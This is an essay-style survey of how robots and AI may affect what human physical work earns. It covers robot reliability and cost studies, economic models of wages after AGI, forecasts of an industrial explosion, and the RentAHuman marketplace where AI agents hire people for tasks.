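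Researchers are also beginning to test directly whether skills transfer to new settings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a robot that had only memorised how to open one lock would do badly.

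### Robots in workplaces

Demonstrations and laboratory trials don't show whether a robot can do a job day after day. Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review compares robots with people task by task. It leaves out most industrial robots now in use because they follow a fixed script or a person controls them remotely.

| Task | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
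| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Over 99% | About the same | In commercial use |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | About 60% | Commercial use for simple items such as towels |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | About 95% over an hour | About a quarter | Laboratory |
| Turning a key | About 52%, averaged with other challenge tasks | About a fifth | Laboratory, with severe limits |
| Taking out rubbish | Not measured | About a tenth | Laboratory, with severe limits |
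| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Not measured | Not measured | Fragments only |

In the furniture case, the closest demonstration was a robot that held planks in position while a person did all the screwing.

Several of these figures come from the companies that make the robots, and small differences between them can matter a lot. A robot that is 92 percent reliable, the rate in the November trials, fails about once in every 13 attempts, while one that is 99 percent reliable fails once in 100. If a person has to fix each failure, the first robot needs about eight times as much help.

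Rivière and Denain think speed is a smaller problem, because a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. That works only if the robot isn't too slow. They put the typical robot at three to ten times slower than a person. Working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, a robot three times slower does about 47 hours' worth of human work a week, a little more than one full-time job, while a robot ten times slower does 14 hours' worth.

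Humanoid robots get the most attention but do little of this work. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy, and its item-picking robot, Vulcan, is a fixed arm that works in an area without people. Rivière and Denain write that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial jobs. They know of no workplace that uses the parcel-sorting humanoid in the table, which the company Figure built. An exception is the Chinese battery maker CATL, which uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. That is impressive if accurate, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. However, the robots work in a factory and handle the same parts every time.

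Robot prices vary widely. A small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree costs $13,500, the household humanoid Neo costs $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which seems to unload heavy boxes faster than people do, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to bring it to the right place. The cheapest of these robots are also among the least capable. In its best-known household performance, the Unitree humanoid waters plants and spills some of the water on the leaves and the floor.

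### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, published on September 30, 2026, is the broadest attempt to measure both what robots can do and what they cost. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. It covers about 900 US occupations and 19,000 tasks, and Claude did much of the rating.

The ratings have four levels, based on where a robot can do a task. The lowest level covers tasks that current robots can't do even in a highly controlled setting, including most of the work in nursing and general repair. The second covers tasks they can do only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line. The third covers tasks they can do in a reasonably orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse. The highest covers tasks, such as driving on a public road, that they can do in places that change unpredictably.

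Physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working hours, according to a Korean news report on the study by Choi (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Robots can do 74 percent of that physical work, or 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly only in limited settings. Together, robots and language models can do about 80 percent of all work, measured by time. The remaining work is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

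Robots can do a task more cheaply than people for a far smaller share of working time, only 0.3 percent. The translator and technology writer Nakamura (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* ("Can robots work for less than people?") that this estimate compares the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work done. The robot's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision.

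Robots can do 97 percent of the tasks in packing, one of the few occupations where they compete with people on cost. Welding shows why there are so few. A robot with cameras can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Choi reports that automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

These figures seem to rate robots' abilities higher than Rivière and Denain's review, which found that most handling tasks were still at the laboratory stage. The two are compatible because Anthropic counts a task as possible even if a robot can do it only in a purpose-built setting. The 34 percent share of working hours therefore doesn't mean that robots could immediately take over a third of jobs.

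The numbers are best treated as rough because they are estimates rather than measurements from workplaces, as Nakamura points out. Claude estimated the hours, abilities and costs, and sometimes inferred that robots could do a task from examples of similar work. Robots often fail to transfer a skill from one object to another, so these inferences probably make them look more able than they are. But robots are improving quickly, so a rating based on published examples may soon be too low. The AI ratings of roofers and dishwashers that Dominski and colleagues collected are uncertain for the same reasons, though they covered software rather than robots.

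Even with better ratings, the 0.3 percent figure would cover only the work people still do. Where robots became clearly cheaper than people, as in much of the welding on car assembly lines, firms tended to install them, and the work dropped out of people's hours. People are cheaper for most of the work that remains. The share would therefore be small at almost any stage of automation, so it is a poor measure of how much work machines have already taken over.

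Anthropic's history of the labour market fits this reading. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment in jobs more exposed to robots fell relative to those in other jobs. Robots may not have caused all of this decline, since many factory jobs also faced competition from imports. But it would be odd to conclude from the 0.3 percent figure that robots have barely mattered.

### The 40-year forecast

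Anthropic estimates that if robot prices follow past trends, robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of job tasks. According to Choi, prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. A further 20 percent drop, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the share of tasks for which robots are cheaper only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

How long this takes depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If they fall by 3 percent a year, a robot will cost about 30 percent of today's price after 40 years. At 10 percent a year, reaching that level would take about 12 years, and at 20 percent, five and a half. Anthropic also ran a version in which progress speeds up. But even in the basic forecast, robots would undercut people at a tenth of all tasks after a price drop about as large as many other machines have had.

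Past trends in robots' prices and abilities also come from a world in which people designed the robots, so they are a poor guide to what happens after superintelligence arrives. Anthropic finds that each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, in 34 years they would still be unable to do half of the work they can't do now. A superintelligence that designed better motors, sensors and training methods could break both trends.

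Even if design became cheaper, robots would still need metal, magnets, batteries and factories, so their prices may fall more slowly than their designs improve. Forecasts about robots have also long been wrong, nearly always because they were too hopeful. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, but they aren't strong evidence about what superintelligent engineers could do, because the forecasts assumed human ones.

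### How much is ability and how much is cost

By Anthropic's figures, 46 of every 100 hours of work in the United States are physical. Robots can't do 12 of those hours in any setting. They can do the other 34 in some settings, but they are cheaper than people for only about 0.3 of an hour. If these figures are right, ability seems to account for about a quarter of the human lead in physical work, and cost for nearly all the rest.

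This understates the importance of ability, because a robot's shortcomings raise the cost of its work. Suppose a $130,000 robot lasts five years and works 140 hours a week. Excluding maintenance and electricity, it costs about $3.60 an hour. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it takes four hours to do an hour of human work, which costs about $14. If it also needs one-tenth of the time of a supervisor paid $30 an hour, that adds $3 an hour, or $12 over the four hours, for a total of about $26. A robot with the same price and lifespan that worked at human speed without supervision would do the same work for about $3.60.

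In this example, most of what an accountant would record as the robot's cost comes from its being slow and unreliable. Rebuilding a workplace to suit robots is a similar expense, since a more adaptable robot could use the place as it is. Ability therefore accounts for well over a quarter of the human lead, although nobody has the data to say how much more.

Robots' software could improve faster than their hardware. Better software can make an existing robot faster and more reliable, and once written, it can run on every robot of the same model. A superintelligence could therefore close much of the gap in ability between robots and humans without building anything, which would also lower the cost per job. But better hands, longer-lasting batteries and cheaper motors have to be manufactured.

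What robots can do still matters most for the technician changing the valve. A cheaper robot would not threaten that job unless it was also much better. Anthropic places general repair among the kinds of work that robots can do the smallest share of, and Schaal's index, which uses a different method, also ranks maintenance among the least exposed. The technician works in buildings that were not designed for robots, on parts that differ from job to job, and often by feel.

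## What human physical work would earn

No robot can yet change the technician's valve at any price. Once one can, the technician's pay will depend partly on what the robot costs.

### The robot's cost as a ceiling

As an invented example, suppose a robot costs $30,000 and lasts for 20,000 hours of work, or $1.50 an hour. Maintenance and electricity add $1.05, for a total of $2.55 an hour. If the robot works at half human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs $5.10. An employer who can buy any number of these robots has no reason to pay a person more than $5.10 an hour for work of the same quality, even if that person needs $8 an hour to live on.

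The robot's cost sets only an upper limit on the wage. If many people compete for the same work, they may bid the wage down to $3.

| What changes | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.10 |
| The robot costs $15,000 | $3.60 |
| The robot lasts 40,000 hours | $3.60 |
| Maintenance and electricity cost half as much | $4.05 |
| The robot works at human speed | $2.55 |
| The robot works at a tenth of human speed | $25.50 |
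| The robot needs a helper, paid $30 an hour, for a tenth of the time | $11.10 |

Speed matters most because doubling it halves the entire cost, whereas halving the robot's price leaves the bill for maintenance and electricity unchanged. At half speed, even a robot that was free to buy would cost $2.10 in maintenance and electricity for an hour's worth of work. Rivière and Denain put typical robots at three to ten times slower than people, which would raise the ceiling to between $7.65 and $25.50. The helper in the last row more than doubles the cost, but the helper's pay is also a human wage, so the ceiling falls if wages fall.

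The wage ceiling differs by task. If the robot carries boxes at human speed but tightens fittings at a tenth of human speed, the ceiling is $2.55 for carrying and $25.50 for tightening, so a person who can do both should tighten fittings. As with Smith's compute, the ceiling is higher while robots are scarce, because their owners can charge more than cost.

### Restrepo's model

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. For each kind of work, which he labels ω,

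X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here X is how much of the work gets done, L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If a machine needs 50 units of compute to do the repairs a person does in an hour, α is 50, and 500 units do as much as ten hours of labour. α is infinite for work that machines can't do, and AGI makes it finite for all work.

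Total output is Y = F(X), where X is the amounts of each kind of work and F combines them. Restrepo assumes that F has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the value of an extra unit of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure, so the technician's repairs probably belong here. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without that work becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

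In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose they left all repairs to people. Compute and everything machines produced would keep growing, but the number of repairs would stay the same. Each extra repair would become more valuable, until it was worth moving compute into repairs. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can be best for the larger one to make both goods. This is why machines can end up sharing every kind of work with people, although Restrepo admits that the result seems to contradict Ricardo's theorem, which might suggest that the two should specialise.

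Once machines and people both do repairs, an hour of human repair work is worth as much as the compute it saves. If each unit of compute can produce $0.20 of output elsewhere, and the hour saves 50 units, the wage is $10. More generally, the wage is A × α, where A is the value of the output from one more unit of compute and α is the number of units an hour of work saves. People earn the most by choosing, from the tasks they can do, the one that would take the most compute to reproduce. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than machines would cost to do it, because otherwise machines would take it over.

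If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where H is all human labour, measured by the compute it saves. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). Suppose H is 100 units. When the economy has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, they receive 1 percent. The repairer still earns $10 an hour in both cases, because A and α haven't changed. So labour's share can shrink towards zero while wages stay where they are.

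Restrepo compares estimates of what brains and computers can do to show how small labour's share could become. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the world's computers could manage about 10²¹ on a 2023 estimate. Computing capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold from that level to match all eight billion human brains. Restrepo cites a possible long-run figure of 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution negligible. However, a brain's capacity isn't the same as the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, so these figures can't show when labour's share would fall.

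Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI, where they produced exactly what such a group used to produce. If that were more than they added to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets have already made output as large as possible, so the workers' wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as before. Some workers can still lose, and the argument requires that the zone have the land, energy and materials it used to have.

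### When the work needs a robot body

A machine needs more than computing power to change a valve. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires, and where necessary he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. In his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, he adds "actuators", the parts that make a machine move. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that his "compute" is better understood as robots.

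Cheaper compute would lower the ceiling on wages less for physical work than for mental work, a difference that is hidden if compute and robots are treated as one bundle. Suppose that doing an hour's worth of human repairs takes $1 of compute and the two robot hours costed above at $5.10. The ceiling on the repairer's wage is then $6.10. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, that ceiling falls only to $5.20, while the ceiling for purely mental work falls by 90 percent. Cheaper compute can't push the repairer's ceiling below the cost of the robots unless some of the compute is used to design cheaper ones.

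If factories can make robots as easily as chips, Restrepo's conclusions still hold, except that wages settle at the value of the compute and robot time a person saves. But compute may grow much faster than the supply of robots. Machines would then produce designs and repair plans faster than people and robots could carry them out. Robot time would become the bottleneck, which would raise the value of human physical work. If a robot that worked half as fast as a person rented for $20 an hour, an hour of human work could pay $40. This would last until the supply of robots caught up, which could take a long time if robots need materials that are hard to get.

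### Doubts about endless growth

In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that labour and compute aren't the only inputs to production. Extra labour can't readily produce more rare earth minerals, for example. To get Restrepo's results, AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, space and energy as well as for labour. This objection is stronger for robots than for software, because every additional robot needs its own motors and batteries.

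Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. They acknowledge that the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but expect them to reach the same physical limits. If AI's costs fall too slowly, investment in compute could level off before machines become cheaper than people at many tasks. They cite an estimate that employers would still find it worthwhile to use people for some visual tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. Twenty years of halving would make a cost about a million times smaller, so the estimate can apply only to tasks that are extraordinarily expensive to automate today.

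They are less sure than Restrepo that workers will benefit. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy already has a good deal of it. Moving from here to full automation could leave workers worse off, especially since wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

They doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, whose human struggle is part of what people pay to see. But growth only requires machines to do enough kinds of work for output to keep rising, so a few jobs that only humans can do would not be enough to undermine Restrepo's conclusion or stop labour's share from shrinking.

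### Land and subsistence

A positive wage may still be too low to live on. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025, guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument uses a standard equation for output,

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is now the level of technology. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, and they add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

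Barnett treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of labour. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 percent, because each worker has less equipment and land to work with. If capital grows tenfold too, the wage falls by only 21 percent. It still falls because investment can't increase the amount of land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves.

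Better technology can make up for this. In the last example, doubling A would restore the wage. Barnett thinks AI could plausibly speed up innovation enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years, but he doesn't think innovation can continue forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase about 10¹²⁹-fold, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the fixed supply of land and other resources pulls wages down again, much as it did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution.

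In those earlier economies, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. Machines remove that limit because they don't starve when wages fall that low. The supply of machine labour keeps growing until its pay only just covers the cost of running the machines, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Machines could also bid up the price of farmland, much as Smith feared with energy.

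Restrepo's argument about the AGI-free zone can't rule this out, because it assumes the zone doesn't have to compete for resources. He acknowledges the gap but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. Benzell and Fradkin are more doubtful, and imagine a powerful AI using up the wood in the forest before people can make anything from it. Even so, Benzell sees a 71 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, up from 70 percent before discussing the paper.

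These probabilities are personal judgements. Barnett's equation shows how wages could fall below subsistence, but not when. His long-run argument is stronger, because it assumes only that resources are fixed and that innovation eventually ends. A collapse within 20 years depends on machine labour growing much faster than both technology and the factories and roads it works with. Robots are progressing slowly, which makes that less likely for physical work.

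### Horses and engines

Tabarrok took a more hopeful view in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (January 2025). Many readers responded by asking about horses, which presumably had a comparative advantage in something but were still replaced by engines. Tabarrok answered these readers and Barnett in *What About The Horses?* in February.

Tabarrok's main objection to Barnett is that AI isn't simply more labour. To be a perfect substitute for people, AI would have to replace them at the same rate in every task. An AI that did the work of ten programmers would also have to be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. But machines' advantages are uneven, partly because of Moravec's paradox. Adding more AI should therefore increase what each person can produce, because a person who takes over a task frees AI for the work it does best. He concedes that wages could still fall if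 the things people make become cheap enough.

A commenter on the essay replied that buyers don't care whether two products are perfect substitutes, only which one does the job more cheaply. This seems right wherever buyers can get as many machines as they want at cost. A robot that is 100 times better than people at one task and twice as good at another still limits what people can earn at both. Another commenter pointed out that raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Robots can't be built that quickly, so Tabarrok's argument fits physical work better than programming.

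He admits that robots could defeat it. He worries most that AI's intelligence will stagnate while robotics advances, producing fairly expensive robots that replace many workers without making society much richer, though he thinks this is unlikely. But robots could also become excellent because AI's intelligence kept improving. Society would then be much richer, but the gap between machines' mental and physical abilities would still close.

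Tabarrok argues that people should do better than horses did because engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, horses couldn't use new technology, and people own the machines and can spend the proceeds on things other people make. The history in *Learning more from horse employment history* fits the first two reasons poorly. Early petrol tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between growing crops. A tractor that could do both appeared in 1924, but in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. So engines were imperfect substitutes for decades, until gradual improvements made them good enough. By 1960, the number of horses in the United States was 85 percent below its peak.

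Technology also made horses far more productive. A horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart. When railways came, the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within three years. But railways relied on horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

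A simple example shows why farmers replaced horses with tractors despite the horses' comparative advantage. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton of goods carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

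The comparison with horses is weaker on the cost of living. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, but horses still lost their work. In the comments, the essay's author suggests that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time kept horses expensive. AI might make everything people need cheaper, including housing and medicine, and the author accepts that this weakens the analogy. Tabarrok's point about ownership also holds, since horses couldn't own tractors or vote on how to share the earnings. But this difference mainly concerns people's other income and what they choose to buy, and doesn't show that their physical work will stay worth its cost.

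### If AI learns office work first

For the next few years, people who do physical work may be in a position more like that of horses in the railway age. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 in three scenarios. It separates workers in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) from all other workers, including electricians and construction workers. The table compares each scenario in 2030 with the same economy without AI.

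| Scenario | Total output | Pay in cognitive jobs | Pay in all other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | +1.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial change | +8.3% | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme change | +32.4% | −11.5% | +33.6% |

Pay outside the office rises because office work and other work complement each other. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects can go ahead, which raises demand for builders. Displaced office workers can't quickly retrain as electricians, so electricians stay scarce. In a version of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts immediately, pay falls by 42 percent in cognitive jobs and rises by 70 percent elsewhere. In the long run, workers in the model move between the groups until everyone earns the same.

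The model assumes that physical work is safe from machines, so these figures don't show that it is. Korinek and colleagues let AI affect only cognitive tasks, and they stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics. The "all other jobs" category also includes work such as nursing, so the gains aren't purely a reward for manual skill. The researchers give no probabilities for the scenarios. Within those limits, the model supports the idea that human bodies become more valuable when AI improves faster than robotics.

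Higher pay would also give employers a stronger reason to buy robots. A wage rise of 33.6 percent makes robots about a quarter cheaper relative to people. But Anthropic's study of robots' abilities and costs suggests that a price cut of about that size would make robots cheaper than people for very few extra tasks. The pay rise alone would therefore bring in few robots, and is a smaller threat to human workers than improvements in the robots themselves.

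How suddenly the higher pay would disappear depends on what had kept robots from doing the work. In Restrepo's model, if the obstacle is technical knowledge, workers who do the last tasks machines can't do may earn a large premium, which vanishes when someone solves the problem. If the obstacle is a shortage of compute, the change is gradual. A shortage of robots would also make the change gradual for physical work, because factories would need time to build them. But if suitable robots were already in place and lacked only the right software, an update could end the premium quickly.

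### Wages and living standards

People whose work pays less than subsistence needn't be poor. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on dividends, government benefits or charity. Restrepo notes that even if land limits production, wages and rents together should still rise. If scarce land lowers wages, workers who own land can gain from higher rents, but those who rent their homes may earn less and pay more for housing.

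In the extreme scenario, all workers together earn only 0.5 percent more by 2030 than they would have without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of total output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. They add that transfers this large have never been made in response to new technology, and that compensation for past upheavals, such as competition from Chinese imports, mostly didn't happen on its own.

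Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income from the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either would require political decisions. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI firms could become powerful enough to shape those decisions. Barnett thinks people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If their wages had already fallen below subsistence, they couldn't support themselves by working.

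## People as the hands of AI systems

AI-directed labour is physical work that people do on instructions from an AI system. For example, an AI system that manages a building can't change a valve, so it has to get a person to do it until suitable robots exist. Kaufman's camera glasses are one way to arrange such work.

Such work could raise demand for human physical labor at first, because that labor would still be scarce after AI made planning cheap. Suppose a building repair costs $900, of which $600 pays for diagnosis, design and supervision and $300 pays for six hours of physical work. If AI cuts the $600 to $10, the repair costs $310. Some owners who used to put up with an overheated room will now have it fixed, and each extra repair requires another six hours of physical work.

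But the same instructions let more people do the work. In Korinek and colleagues' model, pay outside the office can rise by a third because displaced office workers can't quickly retrain as electricians. If instructions through an earpiece can replace much of the training, former accountants can compete for some of those jobs, and pay may rise much less than demand. How far this goes depends on the job, since a worker told by an AI to stop when a nut is tight still has to feel when it is.

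### From directed people to robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, see AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an "industrial explosion", in which physical production speeds up because machines build more machines. Their essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories, and with today's physical technology their number doubles about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines build things to order and copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, including the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

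Moving people out of offices would supply only a small part of a tenfold rise in physical output. By Anthropic's figures, 46 percent of US working hours are already physical, so even if everyone did only physical work, those hours would little more than double. Each hour would then have to produce four to five times as much as it does now. Better instructions might achieve that in a badly run workshop, but a good mechanic already knows what to do and can't work five times faster.

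The yearly doubling in the second stage comes from a calculation of how long a dollar's worth of capital would take to add another dollar's worth if the world's machines, mines and factories produced nothing except more of themselves.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar answer from more detailed data. US input-output tables record what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. Binder uses them to calculate how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy would need to make a larger copy of itself if robots replaced the workers, then finds the fastest rate at which it could grow using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. Output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. People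 therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

These rates apply only once the economy is automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories than before. Demand for human physical labor could therefore peak during this period, before the machines people are building replace them.

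The third stage has the weakest support. Davidson and Hadshar rely partly on experience curves, the tendency for costs to fall as total production grows, and partly on comparisons with living things, some of which multiply within days. Biology shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anyone can design a machine that copies itself as fast as an insect and also makes something useful.

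### Why robots could take longer

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how quickly robots could take over. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks physical projects nearly always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. A robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out and it has to go back to the factory every week, however well it works on the first day.

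Lee also expects most machines to be specialised, with a person nearby to carry parts, unload the truck or fix what breaks. Binder thinks these tasks would do little to slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. But that assumes workers can get to the tasks. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

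Factories and parts also limit robot production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms was about 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

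Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. They think that three years later factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In Binder's model, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years, but that figure includes robots of all shapes.

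Their estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots, and they assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, so they don't rule out a yearly doubling later on. They do suggest that people would remain the main source of physical work for several years after robots became good enough to do it. Ten million humanoids working around the clock at human speed would do the work of about 42 million full-time employees, enough to replace perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the billions of people who do physical work.

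### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a small online market for AI-directed labour, opened on February 1, 2026. AI agents can use it to hire people for tasks such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains that an agent searches a list of people by location and hourly rate, and either messages one of them or posts a task, called a bounty. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photo.

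Far more people have signed up for RentAHuman than it has work for. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported on the site's first days, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected every public listing on February 20. The last row of the table comes from the company's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*.

| 2026 | People registered | Tasks listed | Tasks completed | Source |
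|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 73,000 | A few dozen | Not given | Futurism |
| February 20 | 539,000 | 303 | 37 marked completed | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| March | 590,000 | 11,300 | About 5,500, according to a co-founder | Becher |
| December | 787,000 | Not given | Not given | RentAHuman |

Even the co-founder's figure amounts to less than one completed job for every 100 people registered. Of the 37 tasks marked completed on February 20, 35 had no worker recorded against them. The jump to 11,300 tasks in March may also reflect how tasks were counted rather than real growth. In February the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, which was exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 listings. A single listing could ask for hundreds of people.

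The median listing in February paid $25 per worker, and more than a third paid less than $10. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent on the site. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour. After he applied for tasks himself, one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

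Most of the requesters seem to be people. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 67 percent of the listings came through the ordinary website and 33 percent through channels meant for software. A person can use the software channels, and a program can operate a web browser, so the split is only a rough guide to who is posting. In The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*, Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues that the agents follow instructions from human operators, who also provide the money. On that view, RentAHuman is similar to older sites for odd jobs, but with an AI system as the go-between.

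Much of the work doesn't need a body, either. People could do about 92 percent of the February listings remotely, including many that asked them to follow or promote something on social media. The share of physical work was higher by May 31. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected that day, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the 779 left after YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks, 49 percent required action in the physical world, 37 percent asked for a photo as proof and 31 percent asked for proof of identity. The study measured what listings asked for, not whether anyone did the work or got paid. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the listings.

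The site labelled 676 of the 779 requesters as human, while 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot. Physical action appeared in 75 percent of the agent or bot listings and 45 percent of the human ones. This difference would be expected if agents hire people because the agents have no bodies. However, the 72 listings appeared under only 20 names, 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, and nobody had checked the labels. YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses to test on new data.

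*RentAHuman*, a company profile published by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, predicts that AI will create demand for more human work. One use it lists is paying people to record household chores so that robots can learn them. Those recordings would supply some of the movement data that robots lack, and so help end the need for people to do the chores.

### Businesses run by AI agents

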